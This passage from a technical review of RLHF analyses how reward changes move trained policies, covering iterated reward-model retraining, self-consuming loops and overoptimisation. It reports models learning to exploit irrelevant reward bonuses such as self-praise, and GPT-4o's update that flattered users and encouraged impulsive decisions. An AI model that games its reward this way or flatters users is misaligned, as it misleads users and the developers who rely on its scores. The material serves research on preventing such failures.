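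Kim and Choi also tested how well first-order formulas predict a real training run. When they recalculated the first-order prediction at saved checkpoints, using the optimiser's actual steps, it gave the correct direction for 59 of 60 intervals. The gradient from the start of training could not predict how individual runs would end, because the relevant direction changed as the policy moved.

### Rewarding features the model rarely produces

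A large bonus can have no visible effect if the model rarely receives it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The reward was a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. They tried four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format) on an instruction-following dataset and a dataset of health questions.

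The model came to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the rigid format in health answers, which Wang and colleagues suggest were too rare for the model to discover in time. Rarity would not have this effect at the exact optimum, which does not depend on what the model discovers during training.

The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478 across the six settings. It tended to begin later for features that were more common in unsuccessful answers early in training. Self-praise was the clearest case. Its odds were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and its exploitation began after more than 450 steps on both datasets. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

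These updates harmed performance more than the watermark did. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, while the models that exploited a bonus scored 23.7 to 27.3. On the health benchmark, it scored 47.4 and they scored 36.1 to 44.4.

Wang and colleagues repeated some settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus made the exploitation begin sooner but had little effect on how fast it then spread. The rigid format's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. They attribute this to the difficulty of the format, which the model produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly. Standardisation may also contribute, because the size of the bonus cancels out once the bonus accounts for most of the variation in a group's scores.

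### A slightly modified safety reward

Xu trained a much larger model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text. The training used three reward models, one each for safety, human-values and general prompts. In one comparison, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model and kept the other two, the data and the data mixture the same. In the other, Xu kept all three reward models but removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

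Xu compared the models on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data and reported large differences in both cases. The results fit the theory of policy cliffs, but they are weak evidence for it. Xu does not give the size of the change to the safety reward model, so we can't tell whether a small reward change caused a large policy change. Each condition also has only one model, so we can't measure the variation between seeds. The second comparison doesn't change the reward function, and removing prompts changes which examples share a batch, so the two runs would have diverged somewhat anyway.

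Xu's settings would have allowed a large shift. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the tabular bound on total variation is already 0.99 for a reward change with a span of 0.01. The bound doesn't strictly apply, because Xu also standardised the rewards and used the $k_3$ penalty.

Variation between seeds can be very large. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, all using the same stored responses, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but one run reached 80%. This is an extreme case, since random rewards don't pull different runs towards the same answers, but it shows why a difference between two single runs is hard to interpret.

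### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

In an earlier experiment, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) tested how much reward models differ when nothing is deliberately changed. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

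The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often gave the highest score to different responses when scoring a longer list. The table shows how often two of these reward models gave the highest score to the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
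|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

These figures also limit how far apart the resulting policies can be. A system that samples 16 summaries and returns the one with the highest score is a policy. If two such systems choose from the same lists of 16 and return different summaries 60% of the time, the average total variation distance between them is at most 0.6. It could be much smaller, because the two systems may return any given summary equally often overall while disagreeing about particular lists.

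Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak. When they trained helpful assistants using five reward models with different pretraining seeds, three of the policies ended up writing lists in roughly half their answers. Some of the difference between policies may come from randomness in policy training, which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of the reward model's seed.

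Other changes appeared with every seed. The policies trained on the summary data all wrote longer summaries, and those trained for factual consistency all wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. Switching to a reward model trained with a different seed would not undo these changes, because the reward models share the preference that leads to them.

Later work also finds that a reward model's origins affect its scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined responses from 24 language models and found signs that some reward models favour the styles of particular model families. Kim and Choi also gave the same animal preferences to judges built on different models. The preferences changed every judge's scores, but on largely different lists. The changes had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those from the student's own model. The student showed no clear shift in any combination with a judge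 from the other model family.

### Changing the preference data

A developer can also change the reward indirectly, by editing the data behind it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the example responses for 5% of prompts in a fine-tuning dataset so that they showed a trait such as overconfidence or formality. They also replaced the preference pairs for 5% of prompts with pairs in which only the preferred response showed the trait. Llama-3.1-8B acquired all five traits they tried.

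The altered fine-tuning data also changed the reference policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward. Bhalla and colleagues came closer in a second comparison, where they kept the altered data but subtracted a measure of the trait from the training signal. The trait became much less common.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The best-known case from a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

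OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

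The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so it was not a controlled experiment on the reward. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its account does not include the weight of the new signal or the result of training without it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the added reward is a plausible cause but not an established one.

An added signal can reverse a preference even if the old reward clearly favoured the better answer. Suppose that the old reward gives a flattering answer 0.1 less than a candid one, while the user-feedback signal gives it 0.4 more. If the new reward puts weight $w$ on user feedback and $1-w$ on the old reward, the flattering answer's lead is

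$$0.4w-0.1(1-w)=0.5w-0.1$$

so it scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.2. At a small $\beta$, the optimal policy could change sharply around that weight. Each component of the reward might look reasonable on its own, which is why a developer needs to examine the combined reward.

### Movement between nearly tied responses

A modest change in the log odds between two responses changes their probabilities most when the policy already produces both often. This happens only when the old reward and the reference policy together make the two responses nearly equally likely.

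A small adjustment to an evaluator's scores can decide between single and double quotation marks in Python. Either kind works equally well in most code, so an evaluator that mainly judges code quality has little reason to prefer one. If it had already given single quotation marks 10 points more, adding five points to double quotation marks and subtracting five from single ones would only have made the scores equal.

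Human preference data can leave a similar gap. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used for helpful assistants, lists made up about 8% of the preferred responses and about the same share of the rejected ones. The labels therefore showed no overall preference for lists, but several trained policies wrote them about half the time.

The reward models also seem to be choosing between summaries that are nearly tied. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick scored much higher than an average summary. Reward models from other pretraining seeds usually ranked a different summary first, but on average they still gave the first model's pick about 76% of that gain.

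None of these experiments directly measured the difference between the two alternatives' scores under the old reward. For some features this would be easy. A researcher could change only the quotation marks in a set of programs, score both versions with the old reward, and check whether the policy moves most where the scores are closest.

Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of movement. A test that marks only correctness can't detect a shift between two correct answers. Llama's choice of closing word, for example, moved by 65 points while its accuracy moved by less than 2. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and early users liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy.

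## What happens when the reward model and the policy are retrained in turn?

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose how the reward would change. In iterated RLHF, the developer refits the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses before each new round of policy training, so the new reward depends partly on the old policy. Refitting should help because a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data, and a trained policy soon produces such responses. But a change in the policy also changes the data, which changes the next reward and then the next policy. A small initial change may fade or grow over the rounds.

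### A fixed or a moving reference

Let $\pi_0$ be the supervised model, $r_k$ the reward model fitted in round $k$, and $\pi_k$ the policy trained on $r_k$. If every round uses $\pi_0$ as the reference, the exact optimum is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_k/\beta}$, so each new reward model replaces the last. If $r_2$ corrects an error in $r_1$, that error can affect $\pi_2$ only through the data used to fit $r_2$.

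The alternative is to measure the KL penalty from the previous round's policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that practical iterative algorithms can do this. Each round then tilts the previous policy, and the tilts multiply:

$$\pi_K(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k(x,y)\right)$$

Training $\pi_0$ once on the average of the $K$ rewards, with regularisation strength $\beta/K$, would give the same policy. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore allow as much movement away from $\pi_0$ as one round at $\beta=0.01$. A developer who knows the number of rounds in advance can cancel this extra movement by using $K\beta$ in each round.

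Early errors also persist when the reference moves. Suppose that a good and a bad response start out equally likely and that $\beta=0.1$. The first reward model wrongly scores the bad response 0.3 higher than the good one, and every later model correctly scores the good response 0.1 higher. With a fixed reference, the bad response has a probability of 95% after the first round and 27% after the second. With a moving reference, its probability falls more slowly, from 95% to 88%, 73%, 50% and then 27% in round five, but it keeps falling and reaches 0.2% by round ten.

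An error that recurs in every round accumulates if the reference policy moves. If each reward model scores lists 0.02 too high, their odds are multiplied by 55 after 20 rounds with a moving reference, but by only 1.2 with a fixed one, however many rounds are run. Independent errors do less harm, because their sum over $K$ rounds typically grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, while the effect of a true difference in quality grows as $K$.

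The starting policy also matters, because real runs stop early. In the idealised multiplicative method, each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta\beta$ of the old log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. With $\eta=0.1$, $\beta=0.0001$ and 200 steps per round, about 99.8% of the old log-ratio remains after a round. Continuing from the last policy is then almost the same as using it as the reference, even if the penalty is still measured against $\pi_0$. At such a small $\beta$, a developer who wants to erase the old reward's influence has to restart from $\pi_0$.

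### Four rounds with simulated annotators

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. The policy was Pythia-410M, a small language model that they first fine-tuned on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, so its score is the gold reward. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold reward model chose between the two answers, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps with $\beta=0.0001$. Most results cover eight random seeds, but one configuration has four.

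The first round produced severe overoptimisation. The gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200 nats (units of KL under natural logarithms). Since answers had at most 256 tokens, this is at least about 0.8 nats per token. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at such high KL values.

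Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of passing information from one round to the next. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, and gave clearly higher gold scores than using only the newest data at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, pooling gives the reward model up to 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Quantity seems to matter more than variety, because a sample of constant size drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest data alone. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the reward models from different rounds gave little benefit over using the latest one. With the larger reward models, using the average or the minimum of their scores did almost as well as pooling by the fourth round.

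The gains became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores did not show the full extent of the overoptimisation. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round.

Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. When training continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds, while a run that chose data the same way but restarted from the supervised model improved every round. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the policy trained from it gave steady improvement on average, but the runs with the worst seeds did not recover.

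The formulas for the two references help to explain this. Suppose the compromise moves the starting point a fraction $w$ of the way towards the trained policy, and treat averaging the weights as if it averaged the log-probabilities, which is exact only when the features are fixed. Wolf and colleagues measured the KL penalty in these runs from each round's starting point, so the exact optimum would be

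$$\pi_K\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\left(\frac{r_K+w\,(r_1+\dots+r_{K-1})}{\beta}\right)$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the fixed reference, and setting $w=1$ gives the moving one. Any value in between reduces the influence of an early reward but never removes it.

Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy as another reason, besides persistence, that better reward models failed to pull the policy back. After long training, the policy's answers to a prompt become too similar. If they all earn nearly the same reward, there is almost no gradient. A corrected reward model also can't raise the probability of a good answer that the policy no longer produces.

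The experiment measured gold score and KL from the supervised model, so it shows whether the reward improved but not whether successive policies got closer together.

### When does the loop settle?

Suppose the reference is fixed, and call the reward model fitted on a policy's outputs $r_\pi$. We need to know how much the fitted reward changes when the policy does. Assume there is a number $L$ such that, for any two policies,

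$$\|r_\pi-r_{\pi'}\|_\infty\;\le\;L\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')$$

where TV is the largest total variation distance on any prompt. Imagine two copies of the loop that start the round with different policies. Their fitted rewards differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the policies. The earlier TV bound then limits the distance between the new optima to the reward difference divided by $2\beta$, so

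$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{new}},\pi'_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\frac{L}{2\beta}\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi'_{\text{old}})$$

If $L<2\beta$, every round brings the two copies closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then says that exactly one policy reproduces itself, and that the loop converges to it from any starting point. With $L=\beta$, the distance to this policy at least halves each round, so seven rounds bring it below 0.01. (If $L$ limits the span of the reward change instead of the sup norm, the threshold is $4\beta$.)

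Feedback also magnifies changes that come from outside. Suppose the developer alters the reward in every round by a fixed amount with a sup norm of $\varepsilon$, for instance by adding a length penalty. If $D$ is the distance between the altered and unaltered loops, the next distance is at most $(LD+\varepsilon)/2\beta$. Repeating this gives a limit of

$$D\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta-L}$$

Without feedback, the bound is $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$. It is twice as large at $L=\beta$ and 20 times as large at $L=1.9\beta$. A loop can therefore converge reliably and still be very sensitive to a change in how people judge responses.

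$L$ would be zero if the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly and had unlimited data on every response, because refitting would then give the same reward whatever the policy. In practice, a limited reward model fits best where it has the most data, so its errors depend on the policy.

We can bound $L$ if the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least $\mu>0$ in every direction of parameter space. Let $G$ be the largest gradient of the loss on one example, and $G_r$ the largest gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters. Changing the policy by a given TV distance changes the average gradient by at most $2G$ times that distance, and the curvature limits how far the minimum must move in response. This gives $L\le 2GG_r/\mu$, and the loop contracts if

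$$GG_r<\beta\mu$$

Regularising the policy and regularising the reward model therefore substitute for each other. Doubling $\mu$ by penalising large weights in the reward model helps as much as doubling $\beta$. This applies to data that score one response at a time, or compare one response from the policy with one from a fixed source. If both responses come from the policy, the bound on $L$ doubles. Gauthier and colleagues also assume strong convexity, but acknowledge that it does not hold globally for neural reward models.

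### Two responses on each side of the threshold

Suppose that a prompt has two responses, A and B, with equal reference probabilities, and that $\beta=0.1$. Let $p$ be A's probability under the policy that supplied the data. The refitted rewards are

$$r(A)=L\left(p-\tfrac12\right),\qquad r(B)=-L\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

so whichever response the policy gives more often gets the higher reward. This feedback is reinforcing. It could happen if annotators come to prefer the style they see most. The next policy gives A the probability $\sigma\big(2L(p-\frac12)/\beta\big)$, whose slope at $p=\frac12$ is exactly $L/2\beta$. The threshold for $L$ is 0.2.

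Reversing both signs gives correcting feedback, in which new comparisons reveal the flaws of the more common response. The table shows A's probability over five rounds, starting from 60%.

| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing, $L=0.1$ | 55.0% | 52.5% | 51.2% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Reinforcing, $L=0.3$ | 64.6% | 70.6% | 77.4% | 83.8% | 88.4% |
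| Correcting, $L=0.3$ | 35.4% | 70.6% | 22.6% | 83.8% | 11.6% |
| Correcting, $L=0.3$, pooled data | 35.4% | 53.4% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Below the threshold, the policy's initial preference for A fades. Above it, reinforcing feedback moves the probability of A to 92.9%, or to 7.1% if the policy starts slightly in favour of B. With correcting feedback above the threshold, the probability eventually alternates between 7.1% and 92.9%, because each reward model overcorrects the previous policy's excess.

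In the last row, the reward depends on the average of $p$ over all earlier rounds, as it might if the developer pooled the data. The newest policy supplies a shrinking share of the comparisons, so the reward changes less each round and the oscillation dies out. This may be a second benefit of pooling, besides the larger dataset, though Wolf and colleagues did not test for it. With reinforcing feedback, A would still reach 92.9% under pooling, but more slowly.

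With a moving reference, the log odds in the example start each round from their previous value, so the slope at $p=\frac12$ becomes $1+L/2\beta$ for reinforcing feedback. This is above 1 for every positive $L$, so a small preference grows however strong the penalty is, and increasing $\beta$ only slows the growth. For correcting feedback, the slope is $1-L/2\beta$, and the policy returns to an even split after a small disturbance as long as $L<4\beta$.

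### Performative reinforcement learning

The condition $L<2\beta$ has the same form as results in performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that respond to the policy deployed in them. A recommender system, for example, may change what its users want. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the reward and the transition probabilities depend on the policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. In iterated RLHF, a stable policy is one that is optimal for the reward model fitted to its own outputs.

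Their method deploys a policy, observes the new environment, solves for the best policy there, and repeats. Instead of a KL penalty, they subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|_2^2$ from the objective, where $d(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that a change in $d$ changes the rewards by at most $\epsilon_r$ times as much, and the transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_p$ times as much, all in Euclidean length. With $S$ states, the method converges geometrically to a stable policy if

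$$\lambda\;>\;\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Strong enough regularisation guarantees convergence for any finite sensitivity, but the threshold is a poor guide to how much is needed. With one state, no future rewards and fixed transitions, the threshold is $24\epsilon_r$, but $\lambda>\epsilon_r$ is enough, because the optimum is the probability distribution closest to $r/\lambda$, which moves by at most $1/\lambda$ times the reward change. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold is 240 million times $\epsilon_r$.

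The same pattern appeared in simulations where one agent learned to guide an actor across a grid and other agents, responding through a softmax, could override its moves. With an inverse temperature of 200, the other agents responded so abruptly that repeated retraining failed to converge at $\lambda=1$. With an inverse temperature of 10, retraining converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough, and it converged faster as $\lambda$ increased.

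Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, removed the number of states from the threshold by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their result also requires the transitions' sensitivity to lie below a fixed limit, however strong the regularisation. This limit would not matter for text, where transitions are fixed. However, the result also assumes that no two feasible ways of behaving have the same average features, which is false for language because there are many more possible responses than features.

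A stable policy is not necessarily good. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the policy takes the first with probability $\theta$ and the rewards are $\frac12-\epsilon\theta$ for the first and $\frac12+\epsilon\theta$ for the second. The policy that always takes the second action is stable and earns $\frac12$ per step. A policy that takes the first action a quarter of the time earns an average of $\frac12+\epsilon/8$, because taking the first action raises the reward of the second. Repeated retraining misses this gain because each round treats the current rewards as fixed.

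Finding the better policy requires following the gradient of the whole loop, including the policy's effect on the environment. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the objective includes an entropy bonus that is large compared with the environment's sensitivity, any policy that this gradient cannot improve is globally optimal. They assume that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. Strong regularisation therefore helps with both aims, but it also changes the policy's objective.

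### Is the policy too sensitive for this theory?

Wolf and colleagues discuss the same theory with the reward model as the learner and the policy as the environment that responds to it. Convergence then requires that a small change in the reward model produce a proportionally small change in the policy's outputs. They argue that this condition generally fails, because PPO trains the policy and small changes in the reward can significantly change the optimal policy.

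The paper's claim of a discontinuity is wrong in principle for an exact KL-regularised optimum, because the TV bound gives a finite constant, $1/(2\beta)$, at any positive $\beta$. But at the paper's setting of $\beta=0.0001$, the constant is 5,000, so contraction would need $L<0.0002$. Even a switch to a policy that gave entirely different responses could then not change any fitted reward by more than 0.0002. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit would be 0.2. The paper's conclusion is therefore right in practice, but because the constant is so large and not because of a true discontinuity.

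Their trained policies were also far from that optimum, since 6,000 small PPO steps act like a stronger penalty of unknown size. The loop they ran may therefore have been much less sensitive than the formula suggests. One could estimate $L$ by fitting a reward model to the outputs of each of two successive policies and comparing the two models' scores on the same responses. One could then measure PPO's sensitivity by training a policy against each reward model. If the product of $L$ and PPO's sensitivity were below 1, that would be some evidence that the loop contracts near the current policy.

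### Accounting for the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues write the full gradient of the retraining loop as the usual policy gradient plus a "parameter-steering" term, which measures how generating a response would change the next reward model and hence the policy's future reward. Ordinary retraining omits this term because it treats the current reward model as fixed. They argue that this omission leads to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and then generates data that can reinforce those errors.

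The exact term involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives, so they use a local approximation. When the reward model learns from numerical scores, it is

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the true score and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. This lowers the reward of overrated responses, most of all where the reward model is easy to change. The true score is usually unknown, so a second version estimates the correction from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two updates.

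The exact term may not always help. It credits a response for raising the average reward of everything the policy produces, so a response could get credit for making the next reward model score other responses too high. The local approximation avoids this because it includes only a response's effect on its own score.

In a simulation with ten-dimensional outputs, the ordinary loop approached the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected loop stayed near it. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true score, which is when one would expect $L$ to be large.

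The team then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations. Each time, the policy wrote eight candidate answers and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. The reward model learned from comparisons by another language model, which stood in for human judgement. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a third model judged the results:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
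| Correction with true preferences, against ordinary loop | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Estimated correction, against ordinary loop | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first comparison is not quite fair, because the corrected method used the stand-in judge when choosing answers and the ordinary loop did not. Some of the corrected method's advantage may come from this better information. The estimated correction, which did not use the judge this way, had a smaller advantage, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong ($p=0.029$).

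### Training on outputs that people select

In a related loop without a separate reward model, a model generates several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Researchers call models trained on their own outputs in this way "self-consuming".

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) assumes that people choose among $n$ candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, plus some noise. When $n$ is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$. Repeating this round gives the moving-reference loop with $\beta=1$ and a fixed reward. Over many rounds, the effective regularisation strength shrinks towards zero, and the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs.

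The policy cliff then returns. Zhao and colleagues prove that a reward change of size $\eta$ can move the limit by a TV distance of 1, provided the starting model gives some probability to outputs with rewards below the best by at most $\eta$. If such outputs exist for every $\eta > 0$, an arbitrarily small change is enough. This instability occurs only in the limit. When $n$ is large, a reward change with a span of 0.1 can move the model by at most 0.24 over ten rounds.

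Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution stabilises the loop. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data comes from the reference, one round multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\rho=n(1-\alpha)$. The loop therefore contracts if $\alpha>(n-1)/n$, and a reward change of at most $\eta$ then moves the model, in any round, by at most

$$\frac{\eta\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)}$$

With two candidates and $\alpha=0.75$, a reward change of 0.1 moves the model by at most 0.025. But the condition requires more than half of the data to come from the reference for two candidates, and more than three-quarters for four. For finite $n$, it is not known whether the loop converges with less reference data. For infinitely many candidates, any positive $\alpha$ is enough for convergence if the reference gives positive probability to the best outputs and some further conditions keep the rewards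 and probability ratios bounded.

Mixing data keeps each output's probability at or above $\alpha$ times its reference probability, so two models trained this way are at most $1-\alpha$ apart. But a KL penalty with a fixed reference sets no such minimum, so a large enough reward difference can make an output arbitrarily rare.

People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent preferences by a vector that moves a little towards the average features of the model's outputs each round. When the model is trained only on selected synthetic data, the probability of any single output can go to 1. This happens if the model and the users both start close enough to favouring that output, and the users' preferences also come to match its features.

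With enough reference data, there is again one equilibrium, which the loop reaches from any starting point. The condition is

$$(1-\alpha)(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\quad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where $\tau$ measures how sharply people choose the output they prefer. At $\tau=1$, this allows only 0.28% synthetic data. Even if people chose at random ($\tau=0$), it would allow less than 17%, although any positive amount of reference data would then be enough for contraction.

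In experiments, the condition was much stricter than necessary. Wei and colleagues trained an image generator for 20 rounds at $\tau=5$, where the formula allows about one synthetic image in ten billion. With 10% synthetic data and 90% reference images, the ten image classes stayed close to equally common, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. When all the data was synthetic, the preferred class came to dominate. For example, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of images to more than 95%.

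These runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences, because users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. After 20 rounds, the initial preference retained about 82% of its weight. Repeated selection under a nearly constant preference would have produced much the same takeover.

### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, the model also supplies the reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a simple version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, and the current model is also the reference. The exact optimum is then a power of the old policy:

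$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k\,e^{\log\pi_k/\beta}=\pi_k^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the log odds between any two responses by $1+1/\beta$. With only two responses and $\beta=1$, a response that starts at 51% reaches 99.4% after seven rounds. If it had started at 49%, it would have fallen to 0.6%. This is reinforcing feedback with a moving reference, and as in the two-response example, no value of $\beta$ makes the even split stable.

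Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe the process as a contraction and prove that it overcomes a poor initial model. The contracting quantity is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely response. It is large when the model is unsure and 1 when the model is completely confident. They show that a single round can fail when this quantity is comparable to the number of training samples. Over many rounds, the influence of its initial value decays exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples per round.

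The result requires that the model can represent the optimum in each round, that the most likely response always keeps some minimum probability, and that it always leads the second most likely response by a minimum margin. The margin condition excludes near-ties, where a small initial difference would decide the outcome. The theorem explains how a model can become more confident in its most likely response, and so more consistent, but this improves quality only if that response is good from the start.

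A fixed reference would limit the process. If each round used the log-probability as the reward but measured KL from $\pi_0$, the policy would be $\pi_0$ raised to a power $a_k$, with

$$a_{k+1}=1+\frac{a_k}{\beta}$$

For $\beta>1$ the power converges to $\beta/(\beta-1)$, so at $\beta=2$ the loop settles at $\pi_0^2$, and the response that started at 51% ends at 52%. For $\beta\le1$ the power grows without limit, and the probability of whichever response was slightly more likely at the start again approaches 1.

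## When is stability under reward updates desirable, and how can it be obtained?

Developers want a policy to stay the same when retraining the reward model with a new random seed shifts its scores, but to change when new comparisons show that the old reward model overrated dangerous advice. The KL penalty does not distinguish these cases, because the optimal policy depends on $\delta/\beta$ and not on why the reward changed.

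### The same $\beta$ damps errors and corrections

Suppose an update lowers the reward of an unwanted response by $d$ and changes no other reward. By the log-odds identity, this multiplies the odds of that response against all the others by $e^{-d/\beta}$. To halve the odds, the correction must be

$$d=\beta\log 2\approx 0.69\,\beta$$

| $\beta$ | Correction that halves the odds | Correction that takes a response from 5% to 0.1% |
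|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 0.00069 | 0.0040 |

An error that raises the response's reward by the amount in the second column doubles its odds. An error of 0.07 doubles the odds at $\beta=0.1$ but raises them by only 15% at $\beta=0.5$. However, a correction at $\beta=0.5$ must also be five times as large as at $\beta=0.1$ to have the same effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise notes that weak regularisation can turn a minor error in the learned reward into a large shift in probability.

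A developer who knows how noisy an update is can do better than raising $\beta$ for the whole reward. Write $\delta=c+e$, where $c$ is the correction that the old reward needed and $e$ is error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected correction given the observed change is

$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid\delta]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\;\delta$$

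The best policy is then the optimum for the old reward plus this fraction of $\delta$. If the error has three times the variance of the correction, the developer should apply a quarter of the update. This changes the old policy in the same way as applying the full update with $\beta$ quadrupled for the update alone. Retraining the reward model with several seeds gives an estimate of only part of $\mathrm{Var}(e)$, because errors that come from the data recur with every seed.

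### A stable policy can still be wrong

The bounds on policy change limit how much two policies differ, but both policies can still be bad. If the old and new reward models both overrate confident answers by 0.5, the error cancels out of $\delta$. The policy may hardly move, and both versions will be overconfident.

Optimising harder against a wrong reward can make the results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on them. As policies moved away from their starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

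$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling returns whichever of $n$ responses scores highest, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and that curve then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The curves also imply some room for misjudging the peak, since the whole gain disappears only at four times the peak's KL for best-of-$n$ and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, if they hold that far.

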